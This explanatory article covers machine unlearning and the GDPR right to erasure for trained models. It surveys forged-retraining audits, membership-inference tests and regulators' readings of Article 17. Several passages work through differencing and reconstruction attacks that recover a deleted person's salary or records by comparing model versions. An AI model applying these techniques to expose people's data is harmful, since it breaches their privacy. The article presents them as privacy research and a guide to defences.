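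The regulator still has to decide how much error to accept. Suliman and colleagues imagine a regulator that sets the limit at 0.00000001, the error it sees when it repeats training steps on its own type of chip. An honest company that trained on a different chip could produce errors of 0.000001 and fail. If the regulator raises the limit to allow for every type of chip, a forger can pass with errors a hundred times larger.

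Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the question mathematically. They asked what share of all possible records would produce nearly the same training step as the deleted one, to within an error of ε (here just a distance). Under fairly mild conditions, the share shrinks at least as fast as:

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in a record, and r counts the directions in which changing the record hardly affects the step. With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, the expression equals 0.00000001. So a forger who invents a replacement record would need a very unusual one, and Dixit and colleagues suggest that an auditor could spot it with statistical tests. Their proofs concern imitating one step at a time, and they leave forgeries across several steps as an open question.

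A regulator who kept a copy of the old model also has a simpler way to catch a company that only pretended to retrain, which is to compare the two models. Forging leaves the checkpoints unchanged, so the supposedly retrained model has the same parameters as the old one, and an honest run from a new random start would practically never produce those. Forging is more useful to a company that denies ever having used Ana's data, because then there is no earlier model to compare.

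### Comparing with many retrained models

Another approach is to test directly whether unlearned models behave like retrained ones. The test adapts membership inference to distinguish models that trained on a record and then unlearned it from models that never trained on it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that the usual tests were too easy to pass. Most used one rule for every record, such as "the model has seen this picture if it is more than 90% confident about it". But models may be 95% confident about an ordinary cat whether or not they trained on it. For an odd-looking cat, confidence might be 60% in models that never saw it and 85% in models that failed to unlearn it. The 90% rule would count every model as having seen the ordinary cat and none as having seen the odd one.

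Hayes and colleagues built a separate test for each record. For a given picture, they collected 128 models that had trained on it and then unlearned it, and 128 that had never trained on it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence, then calculated which curve was more likely to have produced a new model's confidence. To do this for a whole category of pictures, they trained 256 networks on random halves of a dataset of 50,000 images and ran unlearning 40 times on each with different forget sets, producing 10,240 unlearned models.

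Before any unlearning, both kinds of test correctly identified more than 78% of the pictures, where guessing would get 50%. The best unlearning methods reduced the one-rule test's accuracy to below 55%. But the separate tests were more accurate than the one-rule test for nearly every method, and many models that had seemed safe were easy to tell from retrained ones.

A contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023 used a similar approach on a larger scale. Its 1,121 teams competed to make an age-guessing model forget some of the people whose face photographs had trained it. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how the organisers estimated ε, the number that limits the difference between the two distributions in the definition of approximate unlearning. For each photograph, they looked for the rule that best separated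 unlearned models from retrained ones and counted its mistakes. Let a be the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. The estimate is the larger of:

log((1 − δ − a)/b) and log((1 − δ − b)/a)

If the rule is wrong 20% of the time in each direction and δ is negligible, ε is about log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If it is wrong half the time, ε is 0. The best entries beat the existing methods. A common shortcut is to compare a model's accuracy on the forget set with a retrained model's accuracy. This was a poor guide to the results, because methods with similar accuracy could have very different values of ε.

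*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) refines these tests by separating two questions they tend to merge. One is whether an outsider can tell that a record was once in the data, and the other is whether its influence has gone. A method that removes too much of a record's influence can make a model suspiciously bad at recognising Ana, which would reveal that the company had deleted her photographs.

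All these tests need many retrained models. The contest used 512, and the organisers' most careful analysis used 1,024 in each of 20 repetitions. Even 1,024 models are far too few to study events that happen once in 100,000 runs, the level at which certified methods often set δ.

Such numbers are manageable for small image classifiers. For a large language model that takes 10^26 operations to train, on the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, they would mean:

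| Test | Retrained models | Computing time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues, for one record | 128 | 4 years | 7 billion dollars |
| The NeurIPS contest | 512 | 16 years | 28 billion dollars |
| The organisers' full analysis | 20,480 | 650 years | 1.1 trillion dollars |

No regulator could do this, and a company that could afford to retrain even once would do better to release the retrained model than to test an approximation against it. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues make the same point about approximate methods in general. They suggest testing a method once and then relying on it for later deletions, but this works only if its performance carries over to new data. When they applied the leading contest methods to a second dataset with little or no adjustment, only some still beat the older methods.

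Ana can do even less to check. If she asks the chatbot for her phone number, the answer won't show whether her data was erased, because a retrained model might still produce the number, and a filter might hide a number the model still contains.

### Auditing what the company did

Thudi and colleagues recommend checking the procedure instead. An auditor would check which records the company removed, which training program it says it ran afterwards, and whether it really ran it. Repeating every training step would take as much computation as training the model, so the auditor would probably repeat a random sample. If 1% of the steps were forged, repeating 300 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time. But Ana's data might appear in only one step out of a million, and 300 checks would find that step about three times in 10,000.

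Cryptography may eventually help with checking. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known forging methods. Thudi and colleagues warned that proof of a calculation isn't enough, because a company could do the calculation correctly on forged batches. The auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

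Unlike an outside test of the model's answers, an audit of the procedure requires the company's cooperation and access to its training data. The audit also can't show whether the forget set was complete, so a company that found only one of the two documents with Ana's phone number could still pass every check.

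## How deletion by retraining can expose people's data

Suppose an auditor confirms that a company found all of Ana's records and retrained its model without them. Someone who sees only the new model can't tell that the company ever trained on her records. But some people may have saved answers from the old model or downloaded a copy, and they can compare the two versions. If Ana's deletion is the only change, any difference beyond the randomness of training comes from her data.

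In the simplest case, a company publishes its average salary before and after one of its five employees asks for their data to be deleted. The average is 44 thousand for all five and 32.5 thousand for the remaining four. Anyone who sees both figures can calculate the deleted salary, in thousands, as 5 × 44 − 4 × 32.5 = 90. Nobody could have worked it out from the first average alone, so publishing the second exposed it, even though the company met the retraining standard exactly. Researchers call this a differencing attack.

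### Recovering the deleted person's data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried such comparisons on classifiers in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. They trained models on 5,000 records each, then removed one record and retrained from scratch. The attacker first practised on similar models trained on other data, then gave a record to the original and retrained models and compared the probabilities they returned. The table gives the chance that the attack ranked a deleted record above one that was never in the data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

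| Model and data | Using the original model only | Using both models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Instagram data from New York | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, census records | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Large neural network, small photographs | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the top two rows, an attacker could learn nothing useful about who was in the data until someone asked for their data to be deleted. Deletion did not expose the handwritten digits, probably because one digit among thousands hardly affects the model.

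The attacker must already have a copy of the record, because this attack only tests whether that record was in the data. Removing several records at once also makes the attack harder. When Chen and colleagues removed ten of the 5,000 records together from the logistic regression, the attack's score fell from 0.972 to 0.842. Batching requests to save computation therefore also gives people some protection.

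In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which the attacker must decide whether an image was deleted, retained or never in the data. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Against full retraining, the attack was right 92.5%, 80.0% and 59.3% of the time on three sets of photographs. When the developer instead adjusted the old model using gradient ascent, the figures fell to 82.9%, 74.9% and 56.9%. Fu and colleagues explain that approximate methods leave some of the deleted images' influence behind, so those images look more like retained ones and can be harder to identify as deleted.

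The attack also worked on a language model with 70 million parameters, but that model only sorted texts into categories. Attacking a chatbot is probably much harder, because one person's writing has little effect on a large model and companies usually change many other things between versions.

An attacker who has the parameters of both versions can sometimes recover a record without knowing anything about it beforehand. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed how this works for linear regression. Suppose a company predicts pay from years of service by fitting a straight line to four employees, who have worked there for 1, 2, 3 and 6 years and earn 20, 30, 40 and 42. The line is:

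pay = 21 + 4 × years

The employee with six years' service asks for deletion, and the company fits the line again:

pay = 10 + 10 × years

The slope changes by 4 − 10 = −6 from the old line to the new one, and the starting value changes by 21 − 10 = 11. The attacker combines these changes with three totals from the original data: the sum of the squared years (50), the sum of the years (12) and the number of employees (4).

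50 × (−6) + 12 × 11 = −168

12 × (−6) + 4 × 11 = −28

Dividing −168 by −28 gives 6, the deleted employee's years of service. The −28 is the gap between that employee's pay and the new line's prediction of 70, so the pay was 42. The general rule is:

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

Here β⁺ and β⁻ are the parameters before and after deletion, C is the table of totals, x is the deleted record and α is a single number. An outsider would not know C but can estimate it from data on other people in the same population, as Bertran and colleagues did.

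On income data from an American census survey, the attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly, even though ordinary membership inference against the same kind of model did little better than guessing. For other loss functions, the attack worked backwards through the Newton step that Guo and colleagues use for deletion. These reconstructions were less exact, but many, including some of small photographs, still closely resembled the originals. All of these models were simple, and the company deleted one record at a time. If it deletes several records together, the same calculation yields only a weighted mixture of them.

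Companies can reduce these risks, though usually by making the model less useful. The score of Chen and colleagues' attack on the logistic regression fell to about 0.55 when the model gave only its chosen label, without probabilities, and to about 0.52 with differential privacy. In a test by Fu and colleagues on a small image classifier, differential privacy with ε = 5 cut the attack's accuracy from 62.9% to 34.6%, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy on new images from 68.0% to 49.8%.

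### Exposing people who never asked for deletion

Ana can weigh the risk to herself before she asks, but her colleagues have no such choice, and her request may expose them too. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, by Aloni Cohen, Refael Kohen, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer, illustrates this with the median, the middle value in a sorted list.

Suppose the company publishes its median salary, and takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of employees is even. The salaries are 30, 32, 34, 34 and 90, so it publishes 34. The employee earning 90 asks for deletion, and the company now publishes 32. That is the exact salary of a colleague who had not asked for deletion, and the employee earning 90 could not have learned it from the first figure. If the company averaged the two middle values instead, it would publish 33, and the employee could still work out the colleague's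 salary as 2 × 33 − 34 = 32.

The paper's other example is harder to dismiss because it uses k-means, a common method for sorting data into groups around their averages. The salary leak can be blamed on publishing a median, which always gives away somebody's salary. In the k-means example, an attacker who contributed some of the data deletes those points one by one. Each deletion shifts a group's average a little, and occasionally exactly one other person's point moves to a different group. The attacker can then calculate that person's value from the change in the averages. This worked several times in simulations, though only on artificial data in which each point was a single number.

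The main theorem concerns a task that is safe if a company does it only once. In this task, a dataset contains real people's records and some blank placeholders. The company must answer a batch of questions about the real records, such as how many of them belong to a certain list of people, and the approximate number of placeholders determines which batch. It can do this with differential privacy by adding noise to the answers and to the count of placeholders, so that one batch of answers reveals very little about anyone.

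Suppose there are 100 batches and an attacker owns the placeholders. Each time the attacker deletes 30 placeholders, the next batch comes up and the company recomputes its answers on the remaining data, as perfect retraining requires. After 3,000 deletions, the attacker has noisy answers to every question. Dwork and Yekhanin showed in 2008 that enough answers of this kind determine almost the whole dataset. Any algorithm that stays accurate on the remaining data gives the attacker the same information. The number of placeholders needed depends mainly on how strong the original privacy guarantee was, so in a large enough dataset it is a tiny fraction of the records.

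The task is very artificial. No ordinary service chooses its questions by counting blank records. The attacker also needs a new set of answers at every step, so if a company retrained once a month, going through 100 batches would take more than eight years. So the theorem is poor evidence that real models leak in this way, but it proves that a company can satisfy the retraining standard perfectly and still reveal nearly all of its data.

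Experiments on image classifiers have found a milder and more realistic effect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, measured how easily membership inference could identify each of 50,000 training images, then removed the 5,000 easiest to identify and trained new models on the rest. At a threshold where the attack wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images from outside the training set, it identified 0.1% of the remaining 45,000 images before the removal and 0.6% afterwards.

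Removing 5,000 images at random made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset alone was not the cause. Carlini and colleagues concluded that unusual images hide other, slightly less unusual ones. If a hospital's data include two patients with a rare disease and one patient's records are removed, the other becomes much easier to pick out. An image's exposure can also depend on only a few others. Removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on one remaining image from 66% to 81%.

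An attacker could exploit this only by getting those particular records deleted, which normally requires having contributed them. But the exposure can also happen by accident, since the people most exposed may be the most likely to ask for deletion. Even if a privacy audit finds Ana's records safe today, they may be exposed after a few people with similar records have theirs deleted.

It is less clear whether ordinary deletions expose the people whose data remain. After deleting a single record, Chen and colleagues could identify retained records slightly better than before, but their score stayed below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that existing attacks did slightly better on the model after unlearning, and that a new attack using the models from before and after unlearning did much better. Fu and colleagues found a larger effect. On one set of photographs, an attack recognised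 76.0% of the retained images as training data before retraining and 82.6% afterwards. They suggest that a model with fewer records to fit will fit the remaining ones more closely. These percentages don't include false alarms, so part of the increase may come from the attack labelling more images as training data, whether or not they were.

### Definitions that start from privacy

Several cryptographers have proposed definitions of deletion that don't require matching a retrained model. Two simple services help to compare these definitions. One publishes an exact total, such as a company's wage bill, and the other is a public notice board where people can post and later remove messages.

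Garg and colleagues took what they call a leave-no-trace approach. They compare the real world, in which Ana gives a company her data and later deletes them, with an imaginary one in which she never contacted the company. The company's stored data and everything other people have seen must be nearly the same in both. This requirement, often called deletion-as-compliance, rules out differencing attacks because nobody else may learn anything from Ana's data, even before she deletes them. For the same reason, it forbids both services. If Ana posts a notice, other people read it, and deleting it later can't change what they have seen. Garg and colleagues also offer a weaker version for companies that share data and pass on deletion requests.

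Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) thought this too strict and proposed deletion-as-control in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*. The company may use Ana's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, its dealings with everyone else must be enough to explain what it stores. If Ben copied Ana's notice and posted it under his own name, the company may keep Ben's copy. Both services are allowed, and so is perfect retraining, since a company that keeps only the remaining records stores nothing that depends on its dealings with Ana. But the definition deliberately does not guarantee secrecy, so the deleted salary of 90 can still be revealed.

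Chourasia and Shah (2023) were concerned that deletion requests themselves can reveal information. Suppose someone reads Ana's notice and then has it removed, along with Ben's if she mentioned Ben or Carlos's if she didn't. Anyone who knows of this plan can tell from the remaining notices whether Ana mentioned Ben. Chourasia and Shah's definition of deletion therefore requires that someone with every record except Ana's could imitate what the company publishes after her deletion, even when earlier publications influenced the requests. Perfect retraining fails this test, and the definition also forbids publishing exact totals and notice boards.

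Even so, it misses some differencing attacks because it checks each publication separately. Suppose a program publishes a random number from 0 to 99, say 37. When the employee earning 90 asks for deletion, the program adds 90 to that number and publishes the last two digits of the sum, 27. Either number alone is random, but anyone who has both can recover the 90.

*Protecting the Undeleted* (2026) proposes a standard to protect the people whose data remains. Someone who knows the first publication and the values of the deleted records must be able to imitate all the later publications without further information, so that those publications reveal nothing more about anyone else. The wage bill meets this standard, because a person who knows the first total of 220 and the deleted salary of 90 can work out the new total of 130. The exact median does not, because the same person could not work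 out the 32.

| Definition | Does perfect retraining always meet it? | Exact total and notice board | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-compliance | No | Forbids both | Rules out most services that share data |
| Deletion-as-control | Yes | Allows both | Earlier and later publications can reveal deleted and retained data |
| Chourasia and Shah | No | Forbids both | Checks each publication separately |
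| The 2026 proposal | No | Allows both, but forbids an exact median | Does not protect the deleted person |

The 2026 proposal works better as a condition added to an erasure rule than as a definition of erasure, since a company could satisfy it by publishing a figure once and ignoring every deletion request. For totals, a company can meet both the proposal and the retraining standard. Suppose it adds random noise to the wage bill of 220 and publishes 223, then later subtracts the deleted salary of 90 and publishes 133. The second figure has the same distribution as a noisy total calculated without that employee, so it meets the retraining standard, and the noise protects the four employees who remain. But anyone who sees both figures can still subtract one from the other to get the deleted salary.

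The same approach works for any model that a company can calculate from a modest number of totals. This includes many of the models that Cao and Yang studied, but not neural networks.

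## What the GDPR requires of a model after an erasure request

If Ana complains to a European regulator that a company ignored her request, the regulator has to apply the GDPR, which does not mention the retraining standard. The regulator must decide whether Ana had a right to erasure, what that right covered and how quickly the company had to act. These questions are fairly routine for a customer file, but for a trained model, lawyers and regulators have given at least five different answers, ranging from full retraining to leaving the model alone.

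### When a company has to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR (EUR-Lex, 2016) lists six grounds for erasure, any of which could arise with a trained model.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data for its purpose | It keeps a training set after it has stopped training on it |
| The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis | A volunteer leaves a medical study |
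| The person objects, and nothing outweighs the objection | Ana objects to a developer's use of her blog |
| The company used the data unlawfully | A hospital trained on patients' records without a legal basis |
| Another law requires erasure | A national law sets a deletion date for the records |
| An online service collected the data from a child with consent | Someone who joined a social network at 13 wants their posts removed |

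Objection is probably the most important ground for erasure from chatbots. Developers who collect text from the web can't ask millions of people for consent, so they usually rely on their "legitimate interests". Article 21 lets Ana object to this use for reasons based on her own situation. The developer must then stop using her data, unless it needs the data for legal claims or can show compelling grounds that override her interests.

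Even if Ana has a valid ground for erasure, an exception may apply. Besides the four mentioned earlier, which include freedom of expression and research, there is a fifth for legal duties and public tasks. The research exception applies only where erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which would be hard to argue for one patient among 100,000. None of the five exceptions concerns the cost of erasure.

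Under Article 12, the company must tell Ana within one month what it has done about her request. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests, but must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. If Ana agreed to training in March and changes her mind in June, the March training is still lawful. This is in tension with the retraining standard, which would undo the March training anyway. The GDPR clearly requires the company to erase the data it still holds, but it is less clear that it must undo a training run that was lawful at the time. The argument for undoing it is stronger when the company never had a right to use the data.

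### Personal data and influence

Article 17 covers personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The retraining standard covers the influence of training examples. The two scopes overlap, but neither contains the other.

Ana's holiday photographs may have helped a model to recognise beaches. Retraining without them removes that influence, even though a slightly better ability to recognise beaches is not information about Ana. The address in her friend's post is Ana's personal data even though her friend wrote it, so a company that removes only her blog before retraining may leave data in the model that she has a right to have erased.

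The legal definition of personal data also covers false information. The CNIL gives the example of someone who objects because a model falsely attributes a crime to them or presents them as dead. A model can produce such a statement even if no training document contains it, so the company may have nothing to put in a forget set.

### The case for full retraining

On the strictest reading of the GDPR, Ana can demand full retraining. *Algorithms that forget* (2023), by Bjørn Aslak Juliussen, Jon Petter Rui and Dag Johansen, supports this reading. As Graßhoff and colleagues quote it, the paper argues that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17 because retraining is "the only current machine unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee".

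SISA and certified removal also come with proofs that they remove the data's influence, so full retraining is not the only proven method in general, though this is roughly true for large language models. It is harder to show that the GDPR requires a method because it is proven. The proofs concern the data's influence on the model, while Article 17 concerns personal data, and Juliussen and colleagues find little clear guidance in the GDPR on how to erase it.

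Their best support may be Article 24, which requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If it can't show that a cheaper method removed Ana's phone number, retraining without every document that contains the number is the safest way to demonstrate compliance. But this supports retraining only as evidence of compliance, so a company with other good evidence would not need to retrain.

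### Whether a model contains personal data

At the other extreme, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. Its argument starts from the way a typical model splits text into fragments, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that reflect how the fragments relate to one another. In some contexts, for example, "ller" becomes more likely to follow "Mü" than "he" is, which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort.

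The authority concluded that such numbers describe patterns of language and contain no information about a woman called Mia Müller. It said they differ from data like exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal because they point to a particular person or something they own. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

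On this reading, Ana has no right to have her data erased from the model. She can still make claims about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the company must comply with the GDPR during training. But if a developer trains a model unlawfully, other companies can lawfully use it.

By the argument from fragments, an ordinary customer file wouldn't contain personal data either, because a computer stores it as small units, none of which is about anyone by itself. The test should be whether somebody can get the information back. Hamburg argued that extraction takes unusual expertise, may be illegal, and requires the original training data to confirm that a result isn't a coincidence. Under EU case law, means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort don't count. But Ana already knows her phone number, so she can recognise it without the training data, and a user might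 see it without attempting an attack.

Other regulators disagree with Hamburg. Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. According to Pesch (2025), two independent sources report that Hamburg explicitly gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. That account is second-hand, but Hamburg's position now looks weak even without it.

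The most authoritative answer comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because their parameters may have "absorbed" personal data even though the parameters look nothing like the original records. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

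Other models pass the Board's test only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use. They should consider how unusual the records are, who has access to the model, what other information those people may have, and how much time and money an attack would take. A model may therefore pass if only a hospital's staff can use it, but fail if the hospital publishes it.

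The likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that protects people on average but has memorised one patient's record is not anonymous. The Board also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, not just the answers users see.

If a model passes the anonymity test, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and Ana's request covers only the dataset. The Board accepts this even if the company trained the model unlawfully and made it anonymous afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep the skill its diagnostic model gained from records it had no right to use, as long as nobody could recover those records. Under the retraining standard, the model would lose that skill.

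According to the Board, regulators can still act against the original training in such cases. They can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The Board mentions retraining as a remedy they may consider before ordering erasure of the whole dataset or model. Regulators can also order erasure when nobody has requested it.

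If a model fails the anonymity test, Ana's right covers it, but the Board doesn't prescribe a method of erasure. It mentions unlearning and suppression among the safeguards that a company can offer, beyond its legal duties, to justify relying on legitimate interests. A model that passes the test can also fail it later if someone discovers a better attack. What counts as anonymous is also still changing. In February 2026 the Board was preparing guidelines that take account of a Court of Justice ruling from September 2025.

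### Weighing the cost

The CNIL, the French regulator, starts from the Board's test and then considers what a company should do when a model fails it. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the cost and difficulty of the remedy.

In one case, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that correctly informs users about public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, and the CNIL considers that the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, the insurance model mentioned earlier reveals a claimant's settlement. The company must in principle propose a solution, even though the claimant had not objected to being in the training data.

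The examples differ in several ways. One person is well known and the other is not, the settlement is more private than a public office, and the insurance model is probably smaller. The examples don't show which difference matters most, so it is hard to say what would happen to Ana, a private person whose phone number is in a very large model.

The CNIL allows companies to batch requests, but it applies the time limits of Article 12, which give a company one month, or up to three with an extension. The monthly retraining described earlier would need an extension because it involves a wait of about six weeks. If the next retraining is too far off, the company can use filters in the meantime.

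The CNIL prefers filters that block personal data in general to filters that block a list of people who have asked for erasure. Such a list needs protection, and blocking particular names can reveal who has objected. For example, if a chatbot discusses everyone in a village except Ana, users might infer that she objected.

A company must also tell Ana whether it has applied her request to the dataset, the model or both. The CNIL adds that if unlearning methods improve, companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse. The duty therefore depends on the state of research, which seems sensible but gives companies little reason to support that research.

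The legal basis for weighing costs is the weakest point. The drafters of the GDPR included an allowance for cost in Article 17's duty to inform other organisations about an erasure request, but not in the duty to erase. The CNIL reasons that the right to erasure mostly follows from the right to object, which does involve weighing the company's grounds. That reasoning works for Ana's objection to the use of her blog, but less well for the volunteer who withdraws consent or the patient whose records a hospital used unlawfully, because neither ground for erasure involves such weighing. In those cases, a company would have to rely on broader principles, such as its freedom to conduct a business.

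In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar compromise for sensitive data, such as health records, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A developer that found such data in a model would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop them from appearing in outputs or reaching other people. The Commission also proposed an unconditional right to object when a developer relies on legitimate interests to process personal data for AI. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can change the proposals, and both must agree before they become law.

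### Leaving the model alone

Some practitioners favour a more relaxed reading, under which a company should delete Ana's data from its datasets, keep them out of future training and leave the existing model as it is. A company can do this quickly and check that it has done so. Developers also replace their models often, so a model trained on Ana's data may soon go out of service.

This seems adequate for an anonymous model, but it is hard to defend when a chatbot gives out Ana's number. The CNIL says people's rights apply to training datasets and to models that aren't anonymous. It accepts that a company may delay or refuse a request concerning the model only if the company can justify doing so. No regulator seems to have tested the practitioners' reading in an enforcement case, so companies that rely on it are taking a legal risk of unknown size.

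The readings lead to different results even in simple cases. Suppose Ana has a valid ground for erasure and no exception applies. In one case, a chatbot has learned her phone number from her old blog. In the other, a hospital's classifier has trained on her scan, but nobody can get any patient's data out of it. Every reading requires the company to delete the blog or the scan from its dataset, so the table covers only the model.

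| Reading | Chatbot that knows her number | Anonymous hospital classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Retrain without the blog | Retrain without the scan |
| Anonymity test | Erase the number, by a method that the Board leaves open | Nothing |
| Proportionality | Retrain, perhaps in a batch, or filter if retraining costs too much | Nothing |
| Leave the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| No personal data in language models | Deal with the chatbot's answers only | Outside the argument, which concerns language models |

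The retraining standard goes far beyond the regulators' view of the law in the case of the classifier, since only the strictest reading of the law requires any change to that model. Regulators are much closer to the standard on the chatbot, because the CNIL still prefers retraining there.

### When a company cannot find the person

All of this assumes that the company can connect the request to something in its model. Under Article 11, an organisation that has no need to know whose data it holds doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to identify people. If the company can demonstrate that it can't identify Ana, most of her rights, including erasure, don't apply unless she supplies information that lets the company identify her.

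This makes sense for an ordinary dataset. The CNIL gives the example of a company that has blurred the faces in a set of photographs. It would be perverse to make the company keep the unblurred faces so that people could ask it to delete them.

Article 11 could excuse almost every company from erasing personal data from its models. The CNIL accepts that, unless a model obviously contains someone's data, a company may be able to demonstrate that it cannot identify people within it. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become "a dangerous loophole" if regulators interpret it too broadly. They support the warning with a shortened quotation, in which the CNIL appears to consider it generally impossible today to identify a particular person in a model. In the full sentence, the CNIL doubts only that a company can find all the data that a model has memorised about a person without further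 information from that person. Finding some of the data is much easier, especially when Ana can point to them.

The CNIL expects developers to tell people what information to provide with a request. Developers can also ask for prompts that people think reveal their data. A developer that still has the training set can search it for the person's data first, then test whether the model has memorised any data it finds. Developers of generative models should prepare a set of questions for these tests in advance. If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may have memorised their data.

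These steps would deal with many cases, but they leave much of the work to Ana. She may not know what the model has learned about her, and she may try the wrong prompts.

Graßhoff and colleagues also see a problem with requiring companies to search harder. Testing a model for one person's data may expose someone else's, and Article 11 exists partly so that companies need not collect information about people just to fulfil their rights.

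The article can also make retraining impossible. According to the CNIL, a company that can't identify people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data in case it needs to retrain. Deleting a training set once it is no longer needed is normally good privacy practice, but the company then can't retrain on everything except Ana's records, and an auditor can't check what the original model was trained on. Keeping less data, as the GDPR encourages, therefore makes it harder to prove that a model meets the retraining standard.

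### What regulators have found in practice

Regulators' experience of erasure so far comes mostly from ordinary records. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports the results for 764 organisations and rates their overall compliance as average. The authorities had contacted 7,943 organisations, and answering was often voluntary, so those that answered probably comply better than the rest.

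Most of these organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Retraining for thousands of people may therefore be a problem for only a few large companies. A hospital with a small classifier and three requests a year could often afford to retrain it.

The authorities found that some organisations applied the exceptions to erasure automatically, without considering each request. A developer with a standing rule that retraining always costs too much would make the same mistake. Other organisations let people close an online account but kept the data in internal systems, much as a company might delete Ana's blog from its dataset but keep using a model that can recite it.

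Many organisations also anonymised data instead of deleting them, but some did this badly, by masking part of a record or replacing names with codes. The Board does not accept these measures as erasure. Properly anonymised data fall outside the GDPR because they no longer relate to an identifiable person. A company might therefore meet Article 17 without retraining by altering the model until nobody can obtain Ana's data from it. It would need good evidence that this had worked, and a model that merely refuses to answer questions about her might be equivalent to a masked record.

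Back-up copies raise a problem similar to that of a model in service. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about back-ups. Many organisations waited for a new back-up to overwrite the old one, which sometimes took a long time. The Board accepts that changing a back-up may be unwise, since its purpose is to preserve data intact, but it wants organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore. A developer could similarly keep a list of deleted documents and exclude them from any later training. The comparison is limited, because a back-up sits unused while a model in service is in constant use.

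The enforcement decisions the Board describes concern more familiar matters. Finland fined a parking company 75,000 euros, partly for keeping data too long, and a court cut the fine to 70,000. The Dutch authority fined a firm 6,000 euros for ignoring requests. Pending erasure cases at the Court of Justice include disputes over a baptism register and an employee's personnel file. Rulings in these cases may clarify the exceptions but are unlikely to settle what erasure from a neural network means.

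Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is separate from formal inquiries. Companies voluntarily discuss products with the regulator, which tries to influence their design before launch. The document's observations on AI have headings for transparency, legal basis, objection, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for erasure. This may be because the regulator works mainly before launch, when Ana's objection can still keep her data out of the training set.

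### Models built on other models

Even if a company handles an erasure request correctly, it can fix only its own copy of the model. Developers often start from somebody else's model and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on their own data. Suppose a hospital downloads a language model that has memorised Ana's phone number and fine-tunes it to summarise medical notes. The hospital's version may contain the number too, even though the hospital never had Ana's blog.

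Graßhoff and colleagues call these derived versions "models in the dark". The people whose data they contain usually don't know that they exist, and companies in the chain rarely know about anyone more than one step away. The original developer's duties depend on how it shared the model:

| How the developer shares the model | Its duty after erasing Ana's data |
|---|---|
| Users reach it only through the developer's service | Update its own copy |
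| It gives copies to particular companies | Inform each of them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) |
| It publishes the model for anyone to download | Take reasonable steps to inform others who use the data, considering cost and available technology (Article 17) |

Beyond notification, the CNIL expects a developer that retrains a model to give its users the updated version and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. This is practical with a dozen business customers but nearly impossible for a public model such as Meta's Llama, which people have downloaded more than a billion times. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software, though the developer would have little power to enforce it.

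Releasing a new version of the original model also does not by itself change the hospital's model. The hospital would have to download the new version and repeat its fine-tuning. If it had combined several models, it might not know which one contributed the number. Releasing a corrected version also lets anyone who kept the old one attempt a differencing attack.

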